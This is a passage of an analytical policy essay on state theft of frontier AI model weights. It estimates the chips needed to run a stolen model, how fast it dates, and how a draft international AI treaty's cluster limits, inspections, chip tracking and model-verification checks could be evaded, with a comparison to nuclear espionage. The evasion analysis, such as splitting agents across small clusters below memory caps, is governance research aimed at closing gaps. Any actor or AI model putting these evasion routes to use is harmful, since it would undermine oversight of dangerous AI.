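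Copies of model weights are hard to trace even when nobody has stolen them. The House committees spent seven months studying American companies' use of Chinese models whose weights are free to download, and concluded that much of it was hard to track. Users can adapt a model, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from. The committees thought these adapted models were far harder to trace than a piece of equipment.

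How much reassurance the empty record offers depends on how many thefts would have become public by now. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there was originally a 30% chance that some state had stolen frontier weights:

- If half of such thefts would be public by now, hearing of none lowers the chance to (0.3 × 0.5) ÷ (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7), or about 18%.
- If only one in ten would be public, it falls to (0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7), or about 28%.

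The second case probably better describes theft by a state. A capable intelligence service would try to leave no trace, and a government that discovered the theft might classify it to protect its sources. OpenAI and Anthropic are also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives them a commercial reason not to announce a breach they are not required to disclose.

The distillation campaigns are some evidence against a large theft. If OpenAI is right, people linked to Moonshot were still trying to extract the reasoning of OpenAI's models in July 2026, which they would have had little reason to do if they already had the weights. But a Chinese intelligence agency could hold stolen weights without sharing them with Moonshot, and a company with an older model's weights would still want the outputs of a newer one.

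## Running a stolen model: how many chips it takes

Running one copy of a large AI model takes between four and sixteen chips, depending on their type, while training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000. The gap is smaller for a state that wants to run a stolen model at scale. Running 30,000 AI agents at once would take roughly 2,000 to 3,300 Nvidia H100 chips, a type introduced in 2022, and more if each agent had to work quickly. The state would also lack much of the software around the model, and its copy would fall behind as the developer improved the original.

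The leading closed developers do not publish the size of their models, but a published model, Mistral Large 4, can stand in for one. Mistral released its weights on 29 October 2026, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. The model has 1.05 trillion weights and uses 52 billion of them for each token, according to Mistral (2026), while reports on the October preview said 49 billion. Large 4 is a guide to a closed model's size but not to its ability. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* lists five Chinese open models that scored higher than the preview.

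Large 4 uses so few of its weights at a time because it is a mixture-of-experts model. It has 128 specialised parts called experts, and at each step it uses four of them plus one that is always on. This saves arithmetic but not memory, because the next token may need different experts, so the chips have to hold all of them.

### One copy

At one byte per weight, Large 4 takes up 1,050 GB. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the model needs at least 14 of them, which leaves 70 GB to spare. Servers usually hold eight chips, so a real installation would probably use 16.

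Newer chips have more memory, and an operator can also lower the precision, which means storing each weight in fewer bits. The table shows the smallest number of chips that can hold the weights alone:

| Chip and its memory | Two bytes per weight (2,100 GB) | One byte per weight (1,050 GB) | Four-bit file (610 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 80 GB | 27 | 14 | 8 |
| H200, 141 GB | 15 | 8 | 5 |
| B200, 180 GB | 12 | 6 | 4 |
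| B300, 288 GB | 8 | 4 | 3 |

Lautier gives the size of the four-bit file in *Mistral Large 4* and adds that Mistral asks for four B200 or B300 chips to run it. Half of 1,050 GB would be only 525 GB, but compressed models usually keep some parts at higher precision, which makes their files larger.

Compression can make a model worse. vLLM's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, a guide to running Large 4's predecessor, warns of a loss of quality in the four-bit version on inputs longer than about 64,000 tokens, which would matter for long tasks. Outside developers have compressed Large 4 to 233 GB, small enough for three H100s, but Lautier knows of no public measurement of how much this lowers its quality.

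The chips also need working memory, because a model stores intermediate results for every token it reads or writes to avoid computing them again. The amount depends on the design. For each token, DeepSeek's V3 model stores 576 numbers in each of its 61 layers, or about 70 kilobytes at two bytes a number. If Large 4 needs as much, a task with 100,000 tokens of instructions, files and notes takes up 7 GB. The spare memory on 14 H100s then has room for ten such tasks, or for one that uses the full million tokens Large 4 accepts.

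### A workforce of 30,000 agents

An agent is a model that works through a task on its own, using tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. Anthropic reportedly had about 30,000 agents running at once in September 2026. One loaded copy of the weights can serve many agents, so the number of chips needed depends mainly on how much text the agents process.

Assume that each agent writes 50 tokens a second, several times faster than a person reads. Assume also that an H100 performs 2 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about a tenth of its rated maximum with one-byte numbers. At two operations per active weight for each token:

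- 30,000 agents write 30,000 × 50 = 1.5 million tokens a second;
- each token takes 2 × (5.2 × 10¹⁰) = 1.04 × 10¹¹ operations;
- the workforce needs 1.56 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, or 780 chips.

The number of chips needed is proportional to the number of active weights. Among the open models that Tom's Hardware lists, GLM-5.3-Flash has 18 billion active weights and would need 270 chips, while Kimi K3 has 104 billion and would need 1,560. The two score almost the same on a general ability index, 42 and 44, so a better model isn't necessarily much larger. But a closed model with ten times as many active weights as Large 4 would need 7,800 chips.

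Even for Large 4, 780 chips is close to a minimum, because memory speed often limits a chip more than arithmetic does. The chip has to fetch weights from memory before it can calculate with them. An H100 fetches about 3.35 trillion bytes a second and can perform almost 2,000 trillion one-byte operations in that time. To stay fully busy, it must use each weight it fetches for about 300 tokens.

Serving software therefore handles requests in batches. Batching is harder with a mixture of experts. Each of Large 4's 128 experts processes only about one token in 32, so a batch would need nearly 10,000 tokens to keep every expert fully used. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) explains that an efficient operator spreads the experts over several servers, so that each chip holds a few of them. The chips then have to pass data between servers over slower links than those inside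 a server. A state with only one or two servers could run the model, but it would get less work out of each chip.

Large batches also slow down each agent. In one set-up described in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, raising each user's speed from about 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each chip's output from about 5,900 to 200.

The simple sum also leaves out the instructions, documents and results of their own actions that agents read. Each token of input needs about as much arithmetic as a token of output. But agents write nothing while they wait for a program to finish or a web page to load, so a real workforce might average less than 50 tokens a second each.

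### What measured rates add

Most of the good measurements are for DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models, which have 671 billion weights, 37 billion of them active. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports a test on 96 H100s, with separate servers for reading and writing. An eight-chip server could read 52,300 tokens a second or write 22,300. The writing rate is about 2,800 tokens a second per chip, which takes 2.06 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The rate assumed in the simple sum is therefore realistic for a well-run system.

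DeepSeek reported that its service produced 168 billion tokens over one day in February 2025, about 1.9 million a second, on an average of 1,814 H800 chips. The H800 is a version of Nvidia's H100 made for China, with slower links between chips. The service processed 3.6 input tokens for each token it produced, and it reused saved results for 56% of the input tokens. Each user received only 20 to 22 tokens a second.

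The research firm SemiAnalysis tests chips at a fixed speed per user. Its *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* gives 74 tokens a second per chip, counting both input and output, when each user gets 50 tokens a second and there are eight input tokens for every output token. *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* gives 982, and *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300* gives 1,779.

The table applies these rates to a workforce that writes 1.5 million tokens a second. It multiplies the number of chips by 52/37, about 1.4, because Large 4 has more active weights than DeepSeek's models. The adjustment is rough, since Large 4 also has more weights in total.

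| Basis | Chip | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sum, writing only | H100 | 780 |
| 96-chip test, writing only | H100 | 760 |
| 96-chip test, reading 8 tokens for each one written | H100 | 3,300 |
| DeepSeek's own service | H800 | 2,000 |
| 50 tokens a second per agent, reading 8 for each one written | B300 | 10,700 |
| Same conditions | H200 | 19,300 |
| Same conditions | H100 | 256,000 |

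The last row is a poor guide to what a state would need, because nobody would build a workforce that way. DeepSeek's model does not fit on a single server of eight H100s, which is probably why those chips did so badly in the test. The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed but has more memory, and it handled 13 times as many tokens. A count in H100-equivalents measures only computing power, so it would treat the two chips as equal.

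The B300 and H200 rows are more serious because they suggest that a workforce of fast agents could need as many chips as a small frontier training run. They probably overstate the need, because the tests treat all input as new. An agent mostly rereads its own earlier work, so the system can save and reuse the results of processing it. Running the agents fast also accounts for much of the chip count. If the B300's highest measured rate, 15,868 tokens a second, applied to the same mix of reading and writing, about 1,200 chips would do the whole job.

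A state that cared about the total amount of work could accept slower agents. At DeepSeek's speeds, about 70,000 agents would produce as many tokens as 30,000 agents running at 50 tokens a second. That makes 2,000 to 3,300 H100-class chips a reasonable central estimate, though it is based on a single family of models and assumes skilled operators.

### Power, and the comparison with training

An H100 uses up to 700 watts by itself. A planning figure of 6 MW for 5,000 of them, or 1.2 kW each, allows for the rest of the server and for cooling. At that rate:

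| Use | H100-class chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of Large 4 | 14 | 17 kW |
| 30,000 agents, simple sum | 780 | 0.9 MW |
| 30,000 agents, central estimate | 2,000–3,300 | 2.4–4 MW |
| Frontier training run | 10,000–100,000 | 12–120 MW |

Newer chips use more power and do more work. Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* reports about 10 MW for the 4,000 or so chips that trained Large 4, or 2.5 kW each. At that rate, the four B200s that can hold the compressed model would use about 10 kW. The 10,700 B300s for a fast workforce would use about 27 MW, more than the smallest training run in the table used.

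The range for training comes from *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), which contrasts it with the few chips needed to run the finished model. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to keep the option of halting AI development. He concludes that they should prevent the training of dangerous models, because controlling everyone able to run one would be much harder. His contrast is fair for a single copy, since training takes about 700 to 7,000 times as many chips. For 30,000 agents, the central estimate of the chips needed is between 2% and 33% of a training cluster, so a thief's advantage at that scale depends on the size of the original training run.

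Mistral's training run was small. Gerke's *Large 4* gives the company's own count as 3,800 Grace Blackwell chips, equal in computing power to roughly 9,000 H100s. That is about 950 times as many chips as the four B200s that can run the compressed version of the model. Mistral trained the model's predecessor on 3,000 H200s, and it runs on one server, according to NVIDIA's *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*. If that server has eight H200s, training took 375 times as many chips as running the model does. But running 30,000 Large 4 agents would take between a fifth and two fifths of the computing power of the cluster that trained the model. A state that steals a model saves less computing power if the developer trained it efficiently. Guillaume Lample, Mistral's chief scientist, told Journal du Net that the largest competitors use between several hundred thousand and a million chips, but he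 was praising his own team's efficiency, and the figure may cover everything those companies run.

The number of chips also doesn't show how much computation a workforce of agents uses over time. By the usual rule of thumb, training a model on 15 trillion tokens takes as much computation as generating 45 trillion tokens, which 30,000 agents would do in about 350 days. If they also read eight new tokens for each one they wrote, they would use that much computation in less than six weeks. A workforce can run on fewer chips than training requires partly because it spreads the computation over a longer period.

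The thief does not have to put those chips in one place. In training, chips have to keep exchanging updates to the weights, and a full set of updates for Large 4 is about 2,100 GB at two bytes each. All 30,000 agents together write only about 6 megabytes of text a second, which a home broadband line could carry. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes to stop secret training by putting chips in groups of 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside that can carry text but not training updates.

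Such groups would suit someone running a stolen model. A group of 128 H100s has 10,240 GB of memory. With Large 4 loaded at one byte per weight, it would have room for about 1,300 agents with 100,000 tokens each, based on DeepSeek's figure for working memory. The full workforce would need 23 groups, or about 2,900 chips, which is close to the estimates from measured rates. Each group would use about 150 kW. A treaty's limits may or may not cover clusters of that size.

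### What the file leaves out

The code to run a published model is easy to get, because the developer describes the model's design and free programs can run the model. A thief who took only the weights of a closed model would also have to work out the design or steal the code.

Learning to run the model efficiently takes longer. DeepSeek published V3 in December 2024 and later described how its own service worked. The SGLang team announced in May 2025 that its free serving program had matched DeepSeek's performance, more than four months after the weights came out. Others could use the model during those months, but they needed more chips for the same output. Engineers working in secret on an undocumented model would probably need longer, unless they already had experience with a similar one.

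The file also leaves out the harness, the software that passes information to the model, carries out its actions and manages which information stays available to it. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. The same weights scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing context.

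A thief would start nearer the lower score. But both scores come from one benchmark, and context management may matter more in puzzles that require a model to remember many earlier moves than in other work. A harness is also ordinary software that a capable team can write, especially with a strong model's help, so the missing tools would delay a state more than stop it.

A stolen weights file lacks some things that a thief doesn't need, including the separate filters that developers use, along with training, to make a model refuse certain tasks. In the cybersecurity tests that Tom's Hardware reports, Astra scored 0% on one exercise and 37%, the best result listed, on another. According to the table, it declined some tasks.

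The hardest thing to replace is the knowledge needed to build the next model. Mistral's scientists told Journal du Net that Large 4 owed much to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. They had built a system that generates hundreds of thousands of isolated practice environments for mathematics, programming and finding software flaws, and had developed new training algorithms. Pierre Stock, the vice-president for science, said Mistral had techniques that other companies lacked, though he has an interest in saying so. Any developer's weights contain the results of such practice, but not the environments, data or code that produced them.

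The thief does get a strong starting point, and can train the model further without repeating the first and most expensive stage. Barnett warns that models able to automate AI research could bring rapid progress in training methods just by running. If the stolen model could do this, many copies of it, working as agents, might rebuild much of what the thief had failed to take.

### How quickly a stolen model dates

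A stolen model stays the same unless the thief trains it further. Lautier reports that Large 4 had three more weeks of reinforcement learning after its preview on 6 October. Its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests whether a model can finish tasks by typing commands, rose from 28% to 41%. A spy who copied the preview would have been well behind before the end of the month. Mistral was also planning a major update within two months of the preview.

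Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that open models, which anyone can download for free, trail closed ones by about four months. A state that stole a closed model on its release day would therefore be, on average, about four months ahead of a state that waited for an open one. If the first state needed those four months to get the stolen model running efficiently, it would gain very little.

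A theft is probably worth more than the four months. Developers use their models internally before releasing them, so a thief who copied one at that stage would gain extra time. Open models can also match closed ones on benchmarks while doing worse on long or unusual tasks. If the US agencies are right that Chinese developers relied heavily on distillation, open models keep up partly because their makers can query the closed ones. The lag could grow if American companies blocked that access.

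Better methods also reduce the computation needed to train an equivalent model. Barnett cites estimates that the amount needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 10,000 chips to train today would take about 3,300 a year later at the slow rate, and fewer than 200 at the fast one. By then, training a model as good as the stolen one might need no more chips than running the 30,000 agents. The range is too wide to give a firm date, but even at the slow rate, much of the saving from theft would disappear within a year or two.

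A stolen model's age matters less when the thief wants one particular ability. A model that can find flaws in today's software can still find them after a better model is released, although defenders using the better model may have fixed many of those flaws by then.

This assumes that other developers keep training. If a treaty stopped frontier training, closed models would stop improving and no new open models would catch up with them, so a model stolen just before the halt could remain among the best in the world for as long as the treaty held.

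## What inspectors could still check after a theft

Under a treaty that limits AI training and tracks chips, inspectors could restrict a state with a stolen model mainly through its chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft of such a treaty. None of its fifteen articles deals with stolen weights, and running a stolen model would not exceed its limits on training. The state would break the treaty if it hid a group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s. Inspectors would have a reasonable chance of finding thousands of hidden chips but would probably miss 16, which is enough to run one copy of a large model.

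Barnett and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote the draft. They want to prevent artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and either could veto its decisions. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

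### Limits on training and on chips

The draft sets its training limits in total arithmetic operations:

| Activity | Operations | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ | Banned |
| Either kind, up to the ban | Above 10²² | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it |
| Either kind | Below 10²² | Unrestricted |

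Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 existing models over the top limit as of mid-2025. Anyone can download the weights of many of these, so they think it is not feasible to stop people using them and try only to prevent large modifications. They allow states to keep running old models. In August 2025 they thought no existing model was clearly capable of doing much to bring superintelligence closer just by running. More capable models have come out since, and Scher and colleagues say that a model that could cause a catastrophe in use would require controls on inference as well.

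The limit on chips helps enforce the limits on training. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s is a "covered chip cluster", which its owner must keep in a declared facility open to inspectors. Governments have 120 days to find and register these clusters, and must update the register at least every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Running at half their maximum speed, they would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with 16 undeclared H100s could therefore reach the lowest training limit, but reaching the highest would be impractical.

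### Which rules the thief would break

Suppose a coalition member has copied the weights of a closed frontier model that a company trained before the treaty began. The table shows how the main provisions would apply.

| Provision | Would running the model breach it? | What inspectors would see |
|---|---|---|
| Training limits (Article IV) | No, because running a model leaves its weights unchanged | No training run |
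| Declared clusters (Article V) | Only if the state hid a covered cluster | A register that might omit some chips |
| Chip production and sales (Article VI) | Only if the state diverted new chips | Shipments that did not match the records |
| Chip-use checks (Article VII) | Only if the state lied about the work or blocked the checks | Inference, which the treaty permits |
| Research limits (Articles VIII and IX) | Only if the agents did restricted AI research | Human researchers, who might know nothing about it |
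| Model reviews (Article XIII) | No, because they cover only models from declared training | Nothing |

The state could also adapt the model. Mistral Large 4, the published model used earlier as a stand-in for a closed one, has 52 billion active weights. At six operations per active weight, each token of training takes about 3.1 × 10¹¹ operations. The state could train a model of this size on about 32 billion tokens without telling anyone. With approval, it could train on up to 320 billion, but it would have to show inspectors its code and data and give them copies of the model on request. A state with a stolen model would presumably stay below the lower limit, which still allows a useful amount of training, about three times the 10 billion tokens in the earlier distillation example.

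A state would break the research limits if it had its AI agents work on better training methods. Scher and colleagues would enforce these limits by interviewing researchers, monitoring their employment and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough that governments might be able to track many of them. Barnett notes that controls aimed at human researchers would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research. Inspectors would find no employment records for 30,000 AI agents, and the few engineers running them need not be well-known scientists.

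Other governments could ask for a challenge inspection of a suspected site. The state would then have 24 hours to let the inspectors in, and officials could meanwhile search people and vehicles leaving the site. That is too little time to empty a large data centre unnoticed, but ample time to erase a file. The coalition's Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus. Its first members are the United States and China, so if either had stolen the model, it could block an inspection of its own sites.

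The draft permits sabotage, military strikes and other forceful measures as a last resort, but only with credible evidence that a state is trying to develop or deploy superintelligence in breach of the treaty. Unauthorised AI development over the training limits is automatically presumed to have that aim, but running an existing model is not. The victim of a theft would therefore need to show what the thief was doing with the model, which is much harder than showing that the thief had it.

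The withdrawal rules come closest to restricting the use of models. A state that leaves must give 12 months' notice and help others certify that it will be unable to deploy systems above the treaty's thresholds. In practice, it would surrender or disable its covered clusters, but it could keep its copy of the weights and any smaller groups of chips.

### Sixteen chips and their memory

As first published, the draft measured clusters only in operations per second. Scher and colleagues acknowledged that memory matters in training but thought speed matters more. Measuring only speed is reasonable for a limit meant to make illegal training too slow to be worthwhile, but for inference the chips also need enough memory to hold the model.

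An H200 counts the same as an H100 despite its larger memory. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export rules, has 96 GB but only about 15% of an H100's computing power. A limit of 16 H100-equivalents therefore allows very different amounts of memory:

| Chip | Number allowed | Total memory |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16 | 1,280 GB |
| H200 | 16 | 2,256 GB |
| H20 | 107 | 10,272 GB |

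Large 4 takes up 1,050 GB at one byte per weight, so the 107 H20s could hold nine copies.

The current version of the draft also covers any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s, or 1,280 GB. This closes the gap for the H200 and H20, but one copy of Large 4 still fits under the limit, with 230 GB to spare. By DeepSeek's figure for working memory, the spare 230 GB is enough for about 32 agents, each handling 100,000 tokens. The four-bit version of the model takes up 610 GB, which leaves room for about 95 such agents.

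To run 30,000 agents, a state would need roughly 320 to 940 such groups, or 5,000 to 15,000 H100s. In an ordinary data centre, the same workforce would need about 2,000 to 3,300 H100s. Splitting up the workforce would therefore be expensive, and parts of it could be illegal, because the draft forbids a state to break up a covered cluster to escape the rule. The draft also treats chips as one cluster if their owner networks them "to perform workloads together".

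It is unclear whether separate groups of agents working on one project would count. The draft also treats machines as one cluster if they exchange data at more than 25 gigabits a second. The 30,000 agents together would write about 0.05 gigabits of text a second, so the state could stay far below that threshold.

Barnett cites a proposal by Rahman (2026) to cap the memory of unmonitored clusters as a defence against distributed training, in which a developer spreads one training run over many small clusters. A memory cap restricts training more than it restricts inference. A common training method uses about 16 bytes of memory per weight, because the chips also store information used to update each weight. With that method, 1,280 GB is enough to train a model of about 80 billion weights, but the same memory can run Large 4, which is 13 times that size.

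A lower limit would help somewhat. Scher and colleagues say the coalition might have to reduce it to eight H100-equivalents. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory, which is still enough for the four-bit version of Large 4. The limit would have to be below 233 GB to rule out even the most compressed version. Each reduction would also apply to more chip owners, and inspectors would have to find smaller groups of chips.

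### Looking for hidden chips

Scher and colleagues rate how useful different methods would be for finding clusters in another country. The ratings are their own judgements, and nobody has tested them in a real search.

| Method | 10,000 H100s | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and aircraft | Very useful | Somewhat useful | Not useful | Not useful |
| Electricity monitoring | Very useful | Not useful | Not useful | Not useful |
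| Physical inspections | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Somewhat useful |
| Tracking the chip supply chain | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Monitoring the black market | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Whistleblowers | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |

A secret data centre for 30,000 agents would need closer to 1,000 chips than 10,000. Satellites might help inspectors find it, but it would use at most about 4 MW, which would not stand out. Scher and Thiergart thought a state could probably hide 5,000 chips, which use about 6 MW, because about 500 data centres worldwide have capacities above 10 MW. Most of the data-centre industry has nothing to do with AI, so inspectors who searched every data centre would spend much of their time on irrelevant ones.

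For this reason Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips from the factory. Fewer than 20 plants make the chips that matter for AI. Taiwan's TSMC has about 90% of the market for the most advanced processors, and two or three companies dominate the market for the special memory they use. Inspectors could record each new chip at the plant and follow it to a declared data centre. Barnett considers this much easier than tracking chips already sold.

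But a thief could use old chips. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even if the lower figure is right, about 2% to 3% of those chips would be enough to run the 30,000 agents. Inspectors who found 97% of the chips would have done well at preventing a frontier training run, but could still have missed enough to run the stolen model. Governments might also stockpile chips before a treaty took effect, or refuse to let anyone count those in military data centres.

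On the paper's expected timeline, inspectors would register clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day and clusters of about 100 by day 100. The smallest covered clusters would take until the second year, although the treaty text gives governments only 120 days. A thief could use the stolen model throughout that period.

Chips could eventually report their own location. A chip would prove its identity with a secret key, and servers in known places would time its replies to estimate its distance. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. Current chips are probably not secure enough against a determined government, and their owners can refuse the software update that would add tracking. Scher and colleagues expect a secure version to take two to five years to develop.

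### Checking what declared chips do

A state might prefer to run the stolen model in a declared data centre, where it could use as many chips as it owned. Inspectors there would mainly have to tell training from inference, using cameras, power and network measurements, and the operator's records of what the chips were doing.

Network traffic is one of the better signs of whether chips are training a model or running inference, and inspectors could also require the slow links between groups of chips described earlier. Scher and Thiergart are less confident about power readings, which a government could probably manipulate to deceive inspectors. If the state had stolen its model, though, even a perfect test would show only that the state was running inference, which the treaty allows.

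To detect the theft, inspectors would need to know which model the chips were running. Barnett describes a stricter system, for use if a catastrophically dangerous model already existed, in which chips could run only approved models. One way to enforce it is to rerun some of the work:

1. The operator records its inputs, its outputs and the model it used.
2. Inspectors choose a sample of these records.
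3. They run the same inputs through the approved model in a data centre that both sides trust.
4. They compare the results with the operator's outputs.

If the operator had secretly used a different model, the results should not match. The coalition would have to approve particular users as well as models, because the stolen model might be one its original developer was allowed to run. Scher and Thiergart call the need for jointly trusted computers "a tall order", since each side would worry that the other could read its secrets. The check also does not cover chips that inspectors have not found.

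*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, published in 2025 by Mauricio Baker and four co-authors, is the most extensive verification plan. It describes six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into AI chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. A state would probably have to defeat several layers to hide a violation. But this plan, too, is designed for projects that use thousands of high-end chips for months. A workforce of 30,000 AI agents could reach that scale, but a single copy of the model would use far fewer chips.

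Scher and Thiergart also consider restricting what nearly all the world's AI chips can run, which they think might be possible in two to six years. They think this would be feasible but very difficult if a model needed more than 64 leading chips, and probably infeasible if it ran on consumer hardware. Large 4 runs on four to sixteen data-centre chips, so restricting it would be harder than in their "very difficult" case, but perhaps still feasible. Barnett, who is more pessimistic, thinks it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on an unmonitored cluster, and that stopping people from using it could then be effectively impossible.

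Neither study is mainly about stolen models. Scher and Thiergart concentrate on locating chips, ruling out large training runs and confirming that an evaluation tested the right model. They treat inference as one of several further problems. Barnett mentions the secret copying of weights, but only as one of many ways governments could lose control of AI.

### Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies

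Someone who knows about a theft can report it, whereas cameras and power meters can only show that chips are running. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews could start within a year because they need no new technology. The draft treaty would offer informants asylum, anonymous channels and protection from retaliation.

The draft might not protect everyone who reports a theft. It covers people who report treaty violations or activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction. Its examples of violations include hidden chips, prohibited training and false declarations. An engineer who knew only that a government had copied a company's weights might have trouble meeting either test. Governments could fix this by adding weight theft to the list.

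The number of people involved is a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues argue that even a carefully divided secret project needs many workers, any of whom might talk. That is true of building and supplying a data centre with thousands of chips, but running one copy of a model takes a couple of servers and a few engineers, whom an intelligence service could choose from staff it already trusted.

The coalition would also depend heavily on its members' intelligence agencies. An agency with a source inside the thief's government might learn about the theft, where the chips are and how the model is being used. But it might withhold the evidence to protect the source, which would make it hard to persuade the Executive Council to order an inspection.

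### Why nobody can verify a deletion

If the other governments proved the theft and the thief agreed to destroy its copy, inspectors could watch officials erase a disk. But, as with the files from Khan's network, they could not tell whether other copies existed. Barnett calls verifiable deletion of model weights "an unsolved problem".

Even the company that trained a model would struggle to prove that it had accounted for every copy of the weights, because developers load them onto many chips during training and save numerous intermediate versions. The company could keep a tamper-proof log of every copy, but someone might still extract the weights from the hardware without leaving an entry. A thief would find it even harder to account for every copy, because it has no trustworthy record of what happened to the file after receiving it.

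The coalition could demand chips instead. The draft lets the Executive Council require a state that breaks the rules to give up AI hardware, which inspectors can count and remove. This would work well against a large data centre but would not help much if the state had a few more chips elsewhere. The state could also use the weights again whenever it obtained new chips.

### Guarding weights as a duty to rivals

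To monitor how people use a model, inspectors must know about every running copy and check what each one does. Scher and Thiergart think the most promising approach is to keep the weights in one or a few data centres and watch those sites closely. They write that strong security for weights "May Be the Only Chance to Monitor Inference".

If a third country stole an American company's weights, China could no longer be sure where the model was running or what it was doing. China would therefore have reason to demand that American companies guard their weights to an agreed standard, and the United States would want the same from Chinese companies. A treaty could make each state responsible to the others for meeting that standard. The duty would have to begin during training, because a copy stolen before the duty took effect would remain outside the system.

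A state would find it difficult to show rivals that it was meeting this duty. Ordinary security is meant to keep outsiders away, but Scher and Thiergart point out that a treaty would also require protection against insiders, including the country that runs the data centre. A government could secretly copy its own company's model, and Barnett thinks this would be much easier for a developer than for an outsider. Rivals would find that copy as hard to monitor as a stolen one. Chinese inspectors would therefore have to make sure that American officials could not remove American weights.

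The inspectors would also have to trust the equipment. A rival might suspect that someone had built a hidden weakness into the chips, and Scher and Thiergart say this concern extends to suppliers such as Nvidia, TSMC, Micron and Intel. They are unsure what would make both sides trust such a data centre, but think it could take years of joint work. Processors with published designs are easier to examine but far slower than the best AI chips.

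An inspector who knew a site well enough to vouch for its defences might also learn where they were weak, and some inspectors would represent the governments most interested in the weights. The draft allows less physical access and more automated checks at sensitive sites, which may protect secrets but would leave visiting inspectors less sure of what they had seen.

Another part of the draft might conflict with strong security. The draft counts cyber operations among the "national technical means" that governments may use to check on one another, provided they respect international law. It also forbids deliberate concealment that impedes these means. A company that kept foreign intelligence services out of its data centre would be protecting its weights, but a rival might accuse it of obstructing verification. Governments would need to agree in advance on which defences were legitimate.

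Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that it would take one to five years to keep weights reliably inside the data centre where a company trained them. They also warned that protection against the most capable states could take many years, and urged governments to start early. The draft treaty does not require this work. In a separate list of steps governments could take now, Scher and colleagues include better security to keep AI away from third parties such as terrorists and rogue states.

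The draft would also create more copies to guard. When a state carried out a training run that needed approval, the coalition's technical body could ask for saved versions of the model, including the finished one. These models would be below the top training limit, so they would probably be less capable than the best existing ones. The draft says the technical body will "maintain robust security practices", but it does not set a standard or say how member states could check those practices.

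## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

The nuclear comparison works fairly well for a state that wants to run a stolen AI model at large scale, because that state still needs thousands of chips and inspectors can look for them. It works badly if the state needs only one copy, which might run on four chips. Every state in the nuclear cases had more left to do than that after a theft, because it still had to make fissile material or get it from someone else.

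| Case | What the state took | What it still needed | Who had the right to track it | What revealed the programme | Time from theft to use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Bomb design, and reports on reactors and enrichment | Uranium, graphite, reactors, a reprocessing plant | Nobody | Fallout from the first test | 4 years to a bomb test |
| Pakistan | Centrifuge designs and a list of suppliers | Centrifuge parts, uranium gas, a bomb design | The IAEA at a few sites, but not at the enrichment plant | Western intelligence | Under 3 years to enriched uranium, about 10 to enough for a bomb |
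| Libya | Centrifuge and bomb designs, bought from Khan's network | Rotors, uranium gas, a conversion plant | The IAEA | American and British intelligence | Never used |
| Iran | Centrifuge designs and parts, bought from the same network | Thousands more centrifuges, and uranium gas | The IAEA | Intelligence tips to the IAEA, and public disclosure in 2002 | About 19 years to a first complete group of centrifuges |
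| Frontier AI weights | The finished model | 4 to 16 chips for one copy, or roughly 2,000 to 3,300 for 30,000 agents | Nobody at present | No confirmed case | Unknown, but perhaps a few months to run it efficiently |

The times measure different achievements, so they are only a rough guide. They seem to depend more on the state's own industry than on the quality of the documents it obtained. Libya had a full set of centrifuge drawings with assembly manuals but never enriched any uranium. The equivalent for a stolen model is a supply of chips and people who can run them. The states most capable of stealing a frontier model probably already have both.

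The table's four nuclear rows also provide evidence from only two espionage campaigns, because Pakistan, Libya and Iran all used designs that go back to Khan's theft in the Netherlands. The table leaves out any thief whose programme nobody discovered.

The comparison is still useful despite these differences. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI, and points out that learning why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also a lesson. It is harder to decide which part of bomb-making the weights correspond to. They could be the finished weapon, or closer to the know-how of the people who built it, with chips as the material that inspectors should track.

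### Weights as a finished weapon

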